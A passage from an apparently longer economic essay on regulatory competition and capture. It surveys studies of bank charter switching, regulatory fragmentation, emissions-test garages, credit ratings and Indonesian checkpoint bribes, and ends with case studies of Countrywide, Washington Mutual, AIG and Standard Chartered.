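The rotation shows how examiners treat banks that cannot choose them. The 2013 version of Agarwal and colleagues' paper hints at what happens when banks can choose. It found wider gaps in states that attracted more new state banks, whether newly founded or relocated.

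A supervisor can lose substantial revenue when a large bank changes its charter. When Chase Manhattan took a state charter after its merger with Chemical Bank in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget. The New York Banking Department lost 27% of its revenue in 2004, when Chase's successor, J. P. Morgan Chase, returned to a national charter. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen 2005), which reports these figures, nevertheless found little sign that competition for banks had made supervision dangerously lax.

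Rosen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, counted 2,298 times that a bank changed its main federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003, an average of 85 a year. About 11% of banks changed at least once, and fewer than 1% changed more than once. A third of the changes followed mergers, which often force a bank to choose between two supervisors, and he left these out of his main analysis.

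Before they switched, these banks earned the same return on assets as banks that never did (0.93% a year) but looked somewhat riskier. They held less equity (8.7% of assets, compared with 9.2%) and had lent out more of their money, though they had written off fewer loans. Many seem to have switched for administrative reasons. About 16% of them belonged to a banking group whose main bank had a different charter, compared with 5% of banks that never switched, so their owners may have wanted fewer supervisors. Managers usually said they wanted new powers, lower compliance costs or an easier way to expand nationwide.

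Rosen then compared each bank that switched with similar banks that did not. Between the year before the switch and five years after it, the return on assets rose by 0.09 percentage points, or roughly 10%. For a bank with $100 million in assets, that means about $91,000 more profit a year. Equity fell by 0.46 percentage points, or about 5%, which left the bank with a thinner cushion against losses. Neither a measure of return relative to its volatility nor the risk of failure changed significantly.

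He concluded that competition between supervisors was probably beneficial, since banks earned more without becoming more likely to fail. The gains came entirely from switches made between 1992 and 2003, as earlier switches made little difference to returns.

That timing is a reason for caution, because American banking was calm and profitable for most of those years, and banks that take on more risk in good times may not fail until the next crisis. Rosen's data end in 2003, so they do not cover how the banks that switched fared in 2008.

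Rosen's earlier article, *Is Three a Crowd* (2003), offers an explanation for the gains. Some examiners want less work, and a bank that changes its strategy gives them more. An examiner who dislikes complicated loans can lower the bank's rating or demand larger reserves until it abandons the new strategy. If the bank can move to a supervisor who understands the new business, its profits may rise without harm to anyone else. The 2005 data loosely fit this explanation, since banks tended to change the makeup of their balance sheets in the years before they switched supervisors.

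### Better ratings after a switch

In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014), Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, studied moves between national and state charters, which replace all of a bank's supervisors at once. In the raw data, about a third of the national banks rated 3 that kept their charter received a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two thirds of those that switched to a state charter. Among state banks rated 3, the share was about a third for those that kept their charter and half for those that switched to a national one.

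These figures alone don't prove that the new supervisors were lenient. A supervisor should turn away unsound applicants, so the banks it accepts may be the ones that were already recovering. To account for this, Rezende used supervisors' fees, which affect a bank's choice of charter but, he argues, don't directly affect its soundness.

New York's fees, for example, jump when a bank's assets reach $50 million. A well-run bank with $51 million would pay a noticeably higher state fee than one with $49 million, so it has more reason to prefer a national charter, though it is no safer or riskier. If banks with this extra incentive to switch also tend to end up with better ratings, switching probably caused the improvement. Rezende tested this using the fee schedules of the OCC and the states, and calculated each fee from the bank's size alone so that its rating could not influence the result.

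He found that switching between state and national charters, in either direction, raised a bank's chance of a rating of 1 or 2 to almost 100%. This suggests that supervisors are more lenient with newcomers than with similar banks they already oversee, as one would expect if they compete for fees. If state supervisors were merely more lenient than the OCC, banks' ratings should improve when they move to a state charter and worsen when they move the other way.

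Rezende's method may be flawed if the theory it supports is true, because a supervisor that fears losing a bank over high fees may give it a better rating to persuade it to stay. Fees would then affect ratings even among banks that never move, and the threat of switching would cause some of the improvement that Rezende attributes to switching itself. Competition would still be causing leniency, but his estimate of what a bank gains from moving would be wrong.

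Rezende also found that banks that had switched failed more often than other banks with the same rating. This may be compatible with Rosen's finding, though the two seem to conflict, because they compare the switchers with different banks. Suppose 1% of banks rated 2 fail, and 4% of banks rated 3. If a hundred banks rated 3 switch charters, receive a 2 from their new supervisor and otherwise carry on as before, four of them will fail. That is the same rate as for similar banks that stayed, which is roughly Rosen's comparison, but four times the rate for other banks rated 2, which is Rezende's. In this example, switching makes the ratings less informative without making the banks riskier, and a supervisor that relies on the 2 will step in later than it should.

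Colonial Bank, for example, changed supervisors in 1997, 2003 and 2008. When it left the OCC in 2008, the agency was preparing to downgrade its rating from a 2 and believed the bank left for that reason. The bank failed in 2009.

### Shopping for leniency or finding a better match

A bank may switch supervisors because its examiner is about to find a problem, or because its examiner doesn't understand its business. In both cases its rating is likely to improve, and its profits may too. Comparing the bank's later performance with that of other banks with the same rating should distinguish the two cases. If the new supervisor simply knows the business better, a rating of 2 from that supervisor should be as reliable as any other 2.

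On that test Rezende's result favours shopping, but it doesn't settle the matter. If Rosen is right that many banks switch when they change strategy, some of the extra failures may come from new strategies that went wrong, not from generous ratings. The answer may also differ between banks. According to the 2013 version of Agarwal and colleagues' paper, small banks tend to choose state charters because these cost less and local supervisors are more accessible. That sounds more like a better match, although "accessible" may mean lenient.

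American authorities have tried to stop the worst cases without ending banks' choice of regulator. In 2009 a council of the banking agencies said that supervisors should reject applicants with serious disciplinary cases pending, and that a bank should keep its existing rating when it moves. Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then restricted conversions by troubled banks, and the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) set out how the agencies would apply it. These rules are aimed at banks like Colonial and do little about a bank that is still rated 2 and leaves early because it expects trouble ahead.

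### Banks moved by law

The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and forced its thrifts to move to other federal agencies in 2011. The economists João Granja and Christian Leuz studied the change in *The Death of a Regulator* and found that the new supervisors were stricter.

Former OTS thrifts increased their small-business lending by roughly 10% compared with similar banks after they came under stricter supervision. The increase was concentrated among thrifts that already had plenty of capital, which suggests to Granja and Leuz that strict supervisors make managers fix poor lending practices as well as requiring more capital. A better-run bank can then find more good borrowers. This is evidence against the idea that leniency helps local businesses, an idea that may have influenced state examiners when unemployment rose.

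This comparison is more reliable than one between banks that chose to change regulators, but departures may still bias it. Agarwal and colleagues mention reports that many small banks left federal charters for state ones after the OTS merged into the OCC. If those that most disliked the new regime left, the remaining thrifts would be the ones that coped best with it. The study shows that the OTS was more lenient than the agencies that replaced it, but not that thrifts had captured it. An agency can also be lenient because it is small, short of expertise or dependent on fees.

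Europe made a similar change in November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of about 120 of the largest banking groups in the euro area. Smaller banks stayed with their national supervisors. In *Supranational Supervision*, the economists Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig compared how much capital different banks had to hold against loans to the same company, so that differences couldn't come from some banks having riskier customers. Banks under the ECB had to hold more capital than nationally supervised banks.

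They also found that national supervisors had treated larger banks more leniently, and that this leniency disappeared under the ECB. Agarwal and colleagues saw the same pattern among American states. In 2013 they had argued that Europe should create triggers that let a distant supervisor step in, especially for large banks and in hard times, because a local supervisor would be tempted to protect them.

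Supervision from a distance also had drawbacks. Banks' internal estimates of risk became less informative under the ECB, which is consistent with local supervisors knowing things that a central one does not. Some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that the ECB did not supervise directly, and companies that relied on the more strictly supervised banks invested less and employed fewer people. Franco Fiordelisi, Ornella Ricci and Francesco Saverio Stentella Lopes found that banks due to come under ECB supervision had already cut their lending more than other banks, apparently to look stronger before the ECB took over.

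Stricter supervision was associated with less lending in the euro area, more small-business lending among American thrifts and no clear change in lending under the American rotation. The European banks were much larger, and many were still recovering from a debt crisis, which could explain part of the difference. Stricter supervision may therefore harm borrowers in some settings and not in others.

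### Lending that moves abroad

A bank can also avoid strict rules without changing its supervisor, by sending its money abroad. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012), by the economists Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma, compared the movement of bank funds between countries with differences in their regulations. It found that banks sent more money to countries with lighter rules.

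Light regulation attracted banks much more strongly to countries that were rich and protected property and creditors well. Banks wanted both few restrictions and reliable courts. Each country's regulator therefore has some reason to worry that strict rules will drive business away, but a poor country can't expect to attract much business just by loosening its rules.

The study covers written rules, while the American studies mostly cover how examiners apply them. It also doesn't show why some countries had lighter rules. A government might have relaxed its rules because its banks lobbied for that, because it wanted foreign money, or because it thought stricter rules unnecessary. For a strict regulator the effect is much the same, and harder to notice than a change of charter, because the bank is still on its books while the riskier lending happens abroad.

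## Statistical studies outside banking

Unlike banks, which can change their charters or move their lending abroad, most companies cannot choose which government agencies regulate them. A chemical manufacturer, for example, answers to separate agencies for its emissions, the safety of its workers and what it tells investors. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) measured how widely federal agencies share the regulation of each listed American company's business. Companies exposed to more agencies had higher costs and spent less on lobbying. The lower lobbying spending could mean that divided oversight discourages capture, but there are other possible explanations.

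### Counting a company's regulators

Federal agencies publish their rules, draft rules and many other decisions in the *Federal Register*, the American government's daily journal. Kalmenovitz and colleagues downloaded its text from 1994 to 2019 and used a program to sort it into 100 topics, such as endangered species and health insurance, based on which words tend to appear together. Every document names the agency that wrote it, so the researchers could calculate each agency's share of the words on each topic in each year.

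They turned the shares into a score with a formula that economists use to measure how concentrated an industry is:

fragmentation of a topic = 1 − (sum of the agencies' squared shares)

If the Securities and Exchange Commission writes 100 words on a topic in one year and the Federal Reserve writes 1,900, their shares are 5% and 95%, and the score is 1 − (0.05² + 0.95²), or about 0.1. The score would be 0.5 for two agencies with equal shares and 0.9 for ten. Average scores for the real topics ranged from 0.34 for investment companies to 0.95 for freedom of information.

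The researchers then ran the same program on companies' annual reports. A company that devotes 70% of its report to a topic scoring 0.4 and 30% to a topic scoring 0.9 scores 0.55. Financial companies scored among the highest because they deal with few topics, but many agencies regulate those topics. Wells Fargo, for example, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the hospital operator HCA.

The score shows which agencies write about a subject, but those agencies cannot always act against the company. Freedom of information probably scores high because every agency has its own procedure for releasing documents.

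The score can also rise when oversight gets weaker. If a lead agency writes 900 words on a topic and a second agency writes 100, the score is 0.18. If budget cuts then reduce the lead agency's output to 300 words, the score rises to about 0.38, although no regulator has joined and the total has fallen by 60%. Kalmenovitz and colleagues think something like this happened to energy conservation and endangered species after the 2016 election. They adjust their results for the total number of words on each topic, which deals with part of the problem.

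### What more agencies cost a company

The researchers followed companies from 1995 to 2019, collecting about 60,000 yearly observations. They compared each company with itself over time and with others in its industry, so a company's consistently high costs could not produce the result.

When a company's score rose by one standard deviation (0.027), its overheads the next year were higher by about 1% of its assets. For a company with $100 million in assets, that is about $1 million on top of roughly $27 million. Its profit fell by about the same amount, and its sales grew about 4 percentage points more slowly. Excluding companies whose assets had changed by more than 20% in a year reduced the effect on sales growth to a little over half its size, so some of that effect may come from companies that were changing in other ways.

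Industries with higher scores also attracted fewer new companies. The median company had 26 close competitors, and the same rise in the score was associated with about six fewer. In the published article, Kalmenovitz and colleagues (2025) add that small companies became more likely to leave. Dividing oversight may therefore shield established companies from competitors even if no agency is captured.

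#### Rules that agencies write together

Two agencies can burden a company by asking for the same thing twice or by making inconsistent demands. For example, one might want pollution reported in metric units and the other in imperial. To separate the two problems, Kalmenovitz and colleagues identified topics on which agencies usually published documents jointly, assuming that agencies that write a rule together will not contradict each other. They then compared companies whose annual reports mostly covered those topics to all other companies.

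| Outcome | Effect of fragmentation, other companies | Effect where agencies mostly write jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Overheads, as a share of assets | +0.545 | +0.432 |
| Return on assets | −53.2 | −28.1 |
| Growth in assets | −241 | −160 |
| Growth in sales | −178 | −158 |

(The figures are regression coefficients, so only the comparison across each row matters.)

Joint rules were associated with about a fifth less extra overhead and a loss of profit about half as large. The difference in sales growth was too small to distinguish from chance, and productivity did not improve. The researchers conclude that contradictions cost companies more than duplication does. That is plausible, but they did not observe contradictions directly, and topics on which agencies cooperate may be easier to regulate for other reasons.

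This result complicates the case for using separate regulators to deter capture. Laffont and Martimort's argument requires that regulators not consult each other, but companies seem to pay less when regulators do. Agencies could get some of both benefits by writing their rules together and inspecting separately. A company would then have one set of requirements to meet, and an inspector tempted by a side deal would still not know what the other inspector had found.

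### Less lobbying, and what it might mean

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also had lobbying records for about 15,000 of the yearly observations. Companies spent less on lobbying after their scores rose. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with a drop of roughly $160,000 to $180,000 a year.

The researchers suggest that a company facing many agencies is less sure where to direct its money, and that winning over one agency achieves less when others regulate the same subject. A summary of the study, *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2026), goes further, describing fragmentation as appearing to reduce capture. This fits the idea that a firm will stop seeking influence if it has too many regulators to win over. But the 2022 paper states that it does not analyse the effects of capture on society, and its data do not show whether any agency favoured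 a company.

Lobbying records also miss much of the effort that companies put into influencing agencies. Libgober and Carpenter (2024), in *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, note that exceptions in the disclosure law let many of the most powerful advocates describe their work as legal practice, which they need not report. Suppose a company spends $500,000 on lobbyists and $200,000 on lawyers who argue its case to agencies. If it cuts the lobbyists to $300,000 and raises the lawyers to $500,000 after several agencies take an interest in its business, its reported lobbying falls by 40% while its total spending on influence rises by 14%. The lawyers' fees would appear in the company's accounts as overheads, where Kalmenovitz and colleagues found an increase.

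Finance is a further reason for doubt, because financial companies face some of the most divided regulation in the data yet lobby agencies heavily. Libgober and Carpenter attribute a delay of more than a decade in implementing some financial legislation largely to campaigns against the agencies that had to write the rules.

A company may also lobby less because it has less money. Kalmenovitz and colleagues adjust for profit and sales, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. Hasan, Gu and colleagues found in *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* that divided regulation made companies more cautious in general and reduced takeovers. A cautious company might cut its lobbying along with other things it could postpone.

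Lobbying could also affect how oversight is divided. American business groups have campaigned against overlapping regulation, and LeBow College of Business' *Regulators and Gatekeepers* reports that the typical company's score fell from about 0.85 to about 0.75 over the period. If the industries that lobbied hardest persuaded the government to simplify their oversight, heavy lobbying would go with low scores even if divided oversight discouraged nobody from lobbying. The researchers measured lobbying after the change in the score, which makes this less likely, but a campaign can last for many years. They also looked for sudden shifts in regulation large enough to serve as a natural experiment and found none.

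If their explanation is right and companies lobby less because they can't tell which agency matters, the drop should be smaller where agencies write rules together, since a company can then approach them as a group. The 2022 paper compares joint with separate rulemaking for costs and growth but not for lobbying, so it doesn't test this prediction. The drop in reported lobbying seems real, but I would not treat it as a measure of capture.

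### Drivers who choose their inspector

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also considered the opposite possibility, that companies with several regulators could benefit by following the most lenient. The higher costs suggest that companies seldom have that choice among federal agencies. Car owners in New York State do have such a choice, because the state licenses private garages to carry out its required emissions tests, and any of them can pass a car.

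The state also fixes the inspection price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage that loses a driver also loses the repair work, which one estimate put at over $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. The garage and the driver can therefore collude without a bribe or even discussing it.

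Bennett and colleagues analysed all 28 million computer-based tests that 11,423 garages performed between 2007 and 2010. For each garage they counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, and they adjusted for each car's model, age, mileage and area. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this turned about one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival seems to have had about three times this average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until a garage had five or six rivals.

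Garages might cluster in places where people look after their cars, which would also raise pass rates. The researchers therefore looked at groups in which competition should matter more or less:

| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby |
|---|---|
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about zero |
| Luxury cars | about zero |
| Garages open for a year or less | +0.29 points |
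| Garages that test only their own organization's vehicles | no increase |

The difference between older and newer cars is the strongest evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored faults just before the test, but the car must then be driven for a while before its computer completes its checks again. The state let older cars take the test with two checks incomplete and newer cars with only one, so the trick worked better on older cars. Better maintenance would not explain why competition mattered only for the cars on which cheating was easier.

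Luxury car owners were less likely than other drivers to change garages when there were rivals nearby. Like other drivers, they paid the garage for tests and repairs, so payment by the inspected party does not seem to be enough to produce the effect unless the garage also expects the customer to leave.

Bennett and colleagues describe new garages as leading the race to the bottom, but their figures support this only in crowded areas. A new garage with no rivals had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than an established one. New garages were more lenient only when they had five or more rivals, and the average test was at a garage with 1.6 rivals.

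The overall effect is small. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition accounted for at least 39,000 extra passes in four years, out of 28 million tests. Earlier studies, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that between 20% and 50% of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. The gap may be partly because drivers will travel much farther than two blocks, so a garage with no close neighbour still has rivals. The researchers cannot be certain that competition caused the extra passes, because garages choose where to open.

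The state audited garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010, at least once each, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. About one garage in 65 was penalised, which may have been too small a risk to outweigh the repair business. False reports fell much further in Gujarat, where plants were assigned auditors at random and could no longer choose them, although the reform also changed several other things.

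### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this business in the United States, and legislators often called for more competition. A third agency, Fitch, then gained a substantial share of the market, growing faster in some industries than in others. In their 2011 article "How did increased competition affect credit ratings?", the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn used this uneven growth to compare the two older agencies' ratings across industries and over time.

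Where Fitch gained more of the market, the older agencies' ratings rose. The ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and they predicted defaults less well. Together these results suggest that ratings rose because the agencies had become more generous, not because companies had become safer. Bennett and colleagues note that inflating a rating, unlike passing a dirty car, is not explicitly illegal, though it still leaves investors with worse information.

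Fitch did not gain its customers at random, so the result is disputed. In a 2015 re-examination, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang adjusted for lasting, unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. They argue that Fitch happened to have a larger share in industries whose ratings were already higher. The evidence of ratings inflation is therefore weaker than the evidence of lenient garages, where the comparison between older and newer cars makes a similar objection harder to sustain.

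A new rating agency can be stricter than the established one. When Standard & Poor's began rating insurance companies, a business that A.M. Best had dominated, it set higher standards than A.M. Best for a similar rating. In a 2012 study, Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found that the insurers that sought a second rating were the better ones within each A.M. Best grade. A strict rating helped them stand out from weaker companies with the same grade, whereas the owner of a polluting car gains nothing from a strict garage.

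Who pays the new agency also matters. Han Xia's 2014 study found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same company. Egan-Jones acted more as a check on Standard & Poor's than as a rival for its customers. It had no reason to please the companies it rated, and its published ratings gave investors something to compare with the older agency's.

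### Truck drivers who must pay at every checkpoint

*The Simple Economics of Extortion*, a 2009 study by the economists Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron, examined Indonesian truck drivers who had to get past every checkpoint on the road. Their illegal payments came to about 13% of the cost of a trip, more than the drivers' wages.

During the study, the Indonesian government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh province under a peace agreement with separatists, and many checkpoints there disappeared. The same trucks continued into North Sumatra, where the agreement did not apply. Olken and Barron could therefore see how officials in North Sumatra responded when drivers had fewer people to pay in Aceh.

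Three outcomes were plausible. If custom fixed the bribe at each checkpoint, bribes at the remaining checkpoints would stay the same, and drivers would save everything they had paid at the closed ones. If one boss controlled the whole road and decided how much a truck could pay, the remaining officials would raise their demands until the total returned to its previous level. If each official set his own bribe, taking into account what drivers paid elsewhere, the remaining bribes would rise, but not by enough to cancel the saving.

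Olken and Barron found that officials in North Sumatra charged drivers larger bribes as the checkpoints in Aceh disappeared, but the total drivers paid in bribes still fell. The theory of separately sold permits predicts both results. Bribes were also higher nearer the end of the journey, when a driver had more to lose by turning back.

Some of the payments were pure extortion, but others bought exemption from a rule. Many trucks were overloaded, and their drivers paid weigh-station staff to let them through. These drivers needed the consent of every official on the road, as a firm does under an all-must-approve rule, and they paid each one for it. Needing more consents made breaking the rule more expensive but not impossible, because almost every official was willing to take a bribe.

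### Needing every overseer or choosing one

| Setting | Whose consent is needed | What went with more overseers |
|---|---|---|
| American federal agencies | Every agency with a rule on the subject | Higher costs and less reported lobbying |
| Indonesian checkpoints | Every official on the road | A higher total in bribes, though each bribe was smaller |
| New York emissions tests | Any one garage | More cars passed |
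| Bond ratings | Often two agencies out of three | Higher ratings in one study, no change in another |

Many financial regulations use the lower rating when a bond has two and the middle one when it has three. If Moody's rates a bond just below investment grade, the level that many institutions require, and Standard & Poor's rates it just above, the bond fails with two ratings but passes if Fitch adds a favourable third. Dion Bongaerts, Martijn Cremers and William Goetzmann found in a 2012 article that Fitch's rating mattered mainly in cases like this. A third overseer that the company chooses to add can therefore help it outvote a strict one.

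Additional overseers tended to make approval easier when only one had to consent and their income came from the parties they judged. Requiring every overseer's consent made business more expensive as overseers were added. The higher costs could come from stricter oversight, duplicated paperwork or, on the Indonesian roads, corruption itself. Neither of the studies in which every overseer had to consent recorded a firm that tried to capture its regulators and failed because there were too many of them.

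Who chooses the overseers may matter as much as how many must consent. If three of a town's ten garages pass every car, a driver with a polluting car who needs one pass will go to one of those three. If the state required passes from two different garages, the driver would go to two of the three, and the second test would only add cost. If the state picked the garages at random, the car would pass one test 30% of the time and two tests about 7% of the time.

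## Cases of financial firms choosing their regulator

An American bank can look for a lenient supervisor, but banks seldom leave a written record of their reasons. Countrywide Financial, the country's largest mortgage lender before the 2008 financial crisis, was an exception. Its papers came out after Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the causes of the crisis. The Commission reported in January 2011, and a Senate subcommittee that had run its own inquiry reported that April. Both could demand emails and examination files that outside researchers almost never see.

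### Countrywide moves to the OTS

Before Countrywide changed regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised its bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised the bank's parent holding company. On 6 December 2006 Countrywide applied to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) to turn the bank into a federal thrift. The OTS approved the application on 5 March 2007, according to its *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007), and from then on it alone supervised both the bank and its parent. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* put the assets that would change supervisor at $88.9 billion.

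Countrywide said publicly that it wanted a single regulator specialising in housing, but its internal papers gave other reasons. A July 2006 briefing paper described the OTS as less intrusive toward holding companies than the Federal Reserve and generally considered "a less sophisticated regulator". It also noted that the OTS rarely carried out extensive on-site examinations. The OCC's top examiner at Countrywide told the Commission that the company's two most senior executives thought the OCC's position on property appraisals would be "killing the business".

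The chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, was most concerned about option mortgages, which let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. A family that owes $400,000 at 6% is charged $2,000 a month in interest. If they pay $1,300 each month, the lender adds the missing $700 to the debt, and after a year they owe about $8,600 more than they borrowed. These loans were very profitable while house prices rose. In August 2006 Mozilo wrote to his executives that the Federal Reserve now seemed "troubled by pay options while the OTS is not".

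The OTS had begun an "outreach effort" in mid-2005, after John Reich became its director, and had promoted the benefits of its supervision to Countrywide. UPI (2008), summarising an investigation by the *Washington Post*, reported that the agency was funded by fees from the firms it regulated and competed with other regulators for the largest ones. According to ProPublica, it called those firms "customers".

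In 2005 examiners from the Federal Reserve and other agencies studied six large lenders, including Countrywide, and found rapid growth in very risky mortgages and falling standards. The agencies drafted guidance telling lenders to check that borrowers could afford the full payment, but opposition from the OTS helped delay it for almost a year. When Countrywide applied to move to the OTS, the Federal Reserve and the OCC could send the OTS their views but had no vote. Under this any-may-approve rule, Countrywide needed approval only from the OTS, which stood to gain its fees.

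These papers are good evidence that Countrywide shopped for a regulator, but they do not show that the move caused much of the damage. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Machine*, Countrywide's option ARM lending peaked in the second quarter of 2005, well before the company moved to the OTS in March 2007. It had already loosened its lending standards twice by then, under the OCC and the Federal Reserve. In August 2007 the company could no longer borrow normally, and the following January it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America.

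Countrywide's move to the OTS changed how soon it had to record losses. HousingWire reported in 2007 that under its old regulators, Countrywide had to record a loss as soon as it eased the terms of a loan. Under the OTS, it could avoid this by convincing the agency that the house was still worth enough to cover the debt. This mattered more as borrowers fell behind, and Countrywide had just eased the terms on about 2,000 loans in one month, twice the rate of a year earlier.

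### Washington Mutual and the insurer kept outside

Washington Mutual was already the largest thrift under the OTS, so it did not need to switch regulators. Its fees made up 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. The FDIC also oversaw Washington Mutual, because the FDIC's insurance fund would have to repay depositors if the bank failed. The two agencies therefore had quite different interests, and the FDIC had a strong financial reason to be strict.

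According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at WaMu and its subprime lender, Long Beach, between 2004 and 2008, including weak lending standards, poor appraisals and loans that broke the bank's own rules. Year after year the OTS asked for corrections, WaMu promised them, and the problems continued. The OTS took no enforcement action to make sure WaMu corrected the problems until the bank was losing billions of dollars. It rated WaMu a 2, meaning sound, until February 2008.

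The Washington Mutual case differs from the side deals in the formal models. The examiners honestly reported what they found, but their superiors did little about it, so rewarding examiners for honest reports would not have helped much.

The FDIC had assigned an examiner to WaMu, but under an agreement between the agencies he needed the OTS's cooperation to take part in examinations. In February 2007 the FDIC asked to read WaMu's loan files to check whether the bank was following the new guidance on risky mortgages. The OTS refused, although it did not plan to check this itself. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the OTS had resisted and at times impeded the FDIC's examinations.

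Washington Mutual had two regulators, but the more lenient one, the Office of Thrift Supervision, decided what evidence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) could see. In Laffont and Meleu's town, the accountant can read the books without the engineer's approval. Because the FDIC lacked such independent access, the arrangement gave little of the protection that the models predict.

The law let the FDIC recommend formal action against a bank and then take that action itself if the main supervisor had not done so within 60 days, but the FDIC never used this power against WaMu. To justify using it, the FDIC would have needed evidence that was mostly in the files it could not open, and it would have been overruling another federal agency about a profitable bank with a good rating. It also could not get around the problem by raising WaMu's insurance premiums, because these depended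 largely on the rating that the OTS set.

By the summer of 2008 the two agencies were arguing openly over whether to rate WaMu a 3 or a 4. The OTS lowered the rating to a 4 on 18 September. Depositors were already withdrawing billions of dollars, and on 25 September the government seized the bank and sold it to JPMorgan Chase. It was the largest bank failure in American history, but because of the sale the insurance fund lost nothing. In a joint report, the inspectors general of both agencies criticised the regulators, the OTS most of all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*.

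The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* describes the OTS's conduct as regulatory capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case is strong in that the OTS plainly put WaMu's interests ahead of the insurance fund's. It is harder to establish that WaMu caused this, since the OTS also believed in light supervision and wanted to keep other agencies off its territory. Either motive could have led it to shut out the FDIC without prompting from the bank.

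### AIG and a regulator too small for it

American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with more than $1 trillion in assets. Around 2000 it opened a thrift, which held well under 1% of those assets. Owning the thrift made AIG a thrift holding company, which put the whole group under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

The trouble came from AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary run largely from London, not from AIG's thrift. The subsidiary sold credit default swaps, contracts in which AIG promised to cover the losses if a bond failed. Many of the bonds depended on American mortgages. If the bonds lost value or rating agencies downgraded AIG, it had to give its customers cash as security, and it had set aside no reserves for these payments.

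AIG had several regulators. State insurance departments supervised its insurance companies, and from 2007 the New York department worked with AIG to reduce a different mortgage risk in its securities lending business. But Congress had barred state insurance supervisors from regulating credit default swaps. The OTS had authority over the whole group and had sought more. European rules required foreign financial groups to have a supervisor in their home country for the entire company, and the OTS persuaded European authorities that it could do the job for AIG.

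The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, the chapter of its report on AIG, shows how little the agency made of that role:

| Date | What the OTS did |
|---|---|
| 2004 to 2006 | Its lead examiner did not know about the credit default swaps, though AIG's annual reports described them |
| July 2007 | It made a limited review, judged the risk too small to measure and postponed a fuller one |
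| February 2008 | AIG reported billions of dollars in losses and serious weaknesses in how it valued the contracts; the OTS did not start an in-depth review |
| August 2008 | It told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it was generally comfortable with AIG's ability to raise cash |
| September 2008 | It began the in-depth review ten days before AIG asked for a rescue |
| October 2008 | It finished the review, a month after the rescue |

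The New York Fed disagreed with the OTS about AIG in August 2008. One of its analysts listed six dangers, including the cash that AIG would owe if its credit rating fell. The analysis was right, but the New York Fed had no supervisory authority over AIG and could do little with it. It had begun studying the company only that summer, while considering which large firms might need emergency loans. In September it lent AIG $85 billion to prevent a collapse, and the government's total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion.

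The Commission counted AIG as a case of regulatory arbitrage, partly because it had selected "a weak federal regulator". This may give too much weight to the choice of the OTS. An act of Congress had exempted the swaps from most regulation, and a different holding company supervisor would still have had to notice a risk that AIG's own managers underestimated. Reich, the OTS's director until early 2009, blamed his agency's size, which can cause oversight to fail even if no one has captured the agency. He told the Commission that for the OTS to pretend it had total responsibility for AIG was "like a gnat on an elephant".

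### New York acts against Standard Chartered

Standard Chartered, a British bank, moved dollars around the world through a New York branch that both the state and the Federal Reserve supervised. In early 2010 the bank told American authorities that it might have broken sanctions on Iran, and several federal agencies and the Manhattan district attorney began to investigate. Two and a half years later they had still not brought a case.

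On 6 August 2012 New York's Department of Financial Services acted alone against Standard Chartered. The state had created the department less than a year earlier by merging its banking and insurance regulators. Its head, Benjamin Lawsky, accused the bank of hiding Iranian involvement in about 60,000 payments worth at least $250 billion. Until November 2008 American rules had allowed some payments for Iranian customers to pass through New York if they began and ended abroad. Lawsky alleged that the bank removed the customers' names, so nobody in New York could check whether a payment qualified. He ordered the bank to explain why he should not revoke its licence.

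Lawsky's threat to revoke the bank's licence worked because he could carry it out without anyone's consent, and because losing the licence would have cut off the bank's own route to the dollar system. The bank's shares fell about 16% the next day. On 14 August it agreed to pay the state $340 million and accept an outside monitor. In December it reached separate settlements with the federal authorities and the district attorney for a further $327 million.

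New York also had a financial reason to go first, since it received the whole $340 million and would have had to share the proceeds of a joint settlement. American penalties can therefore work like the reward in Laffont and Meleu's model for a regulator that is the only one to report, although nobody designed them with that model in mind.

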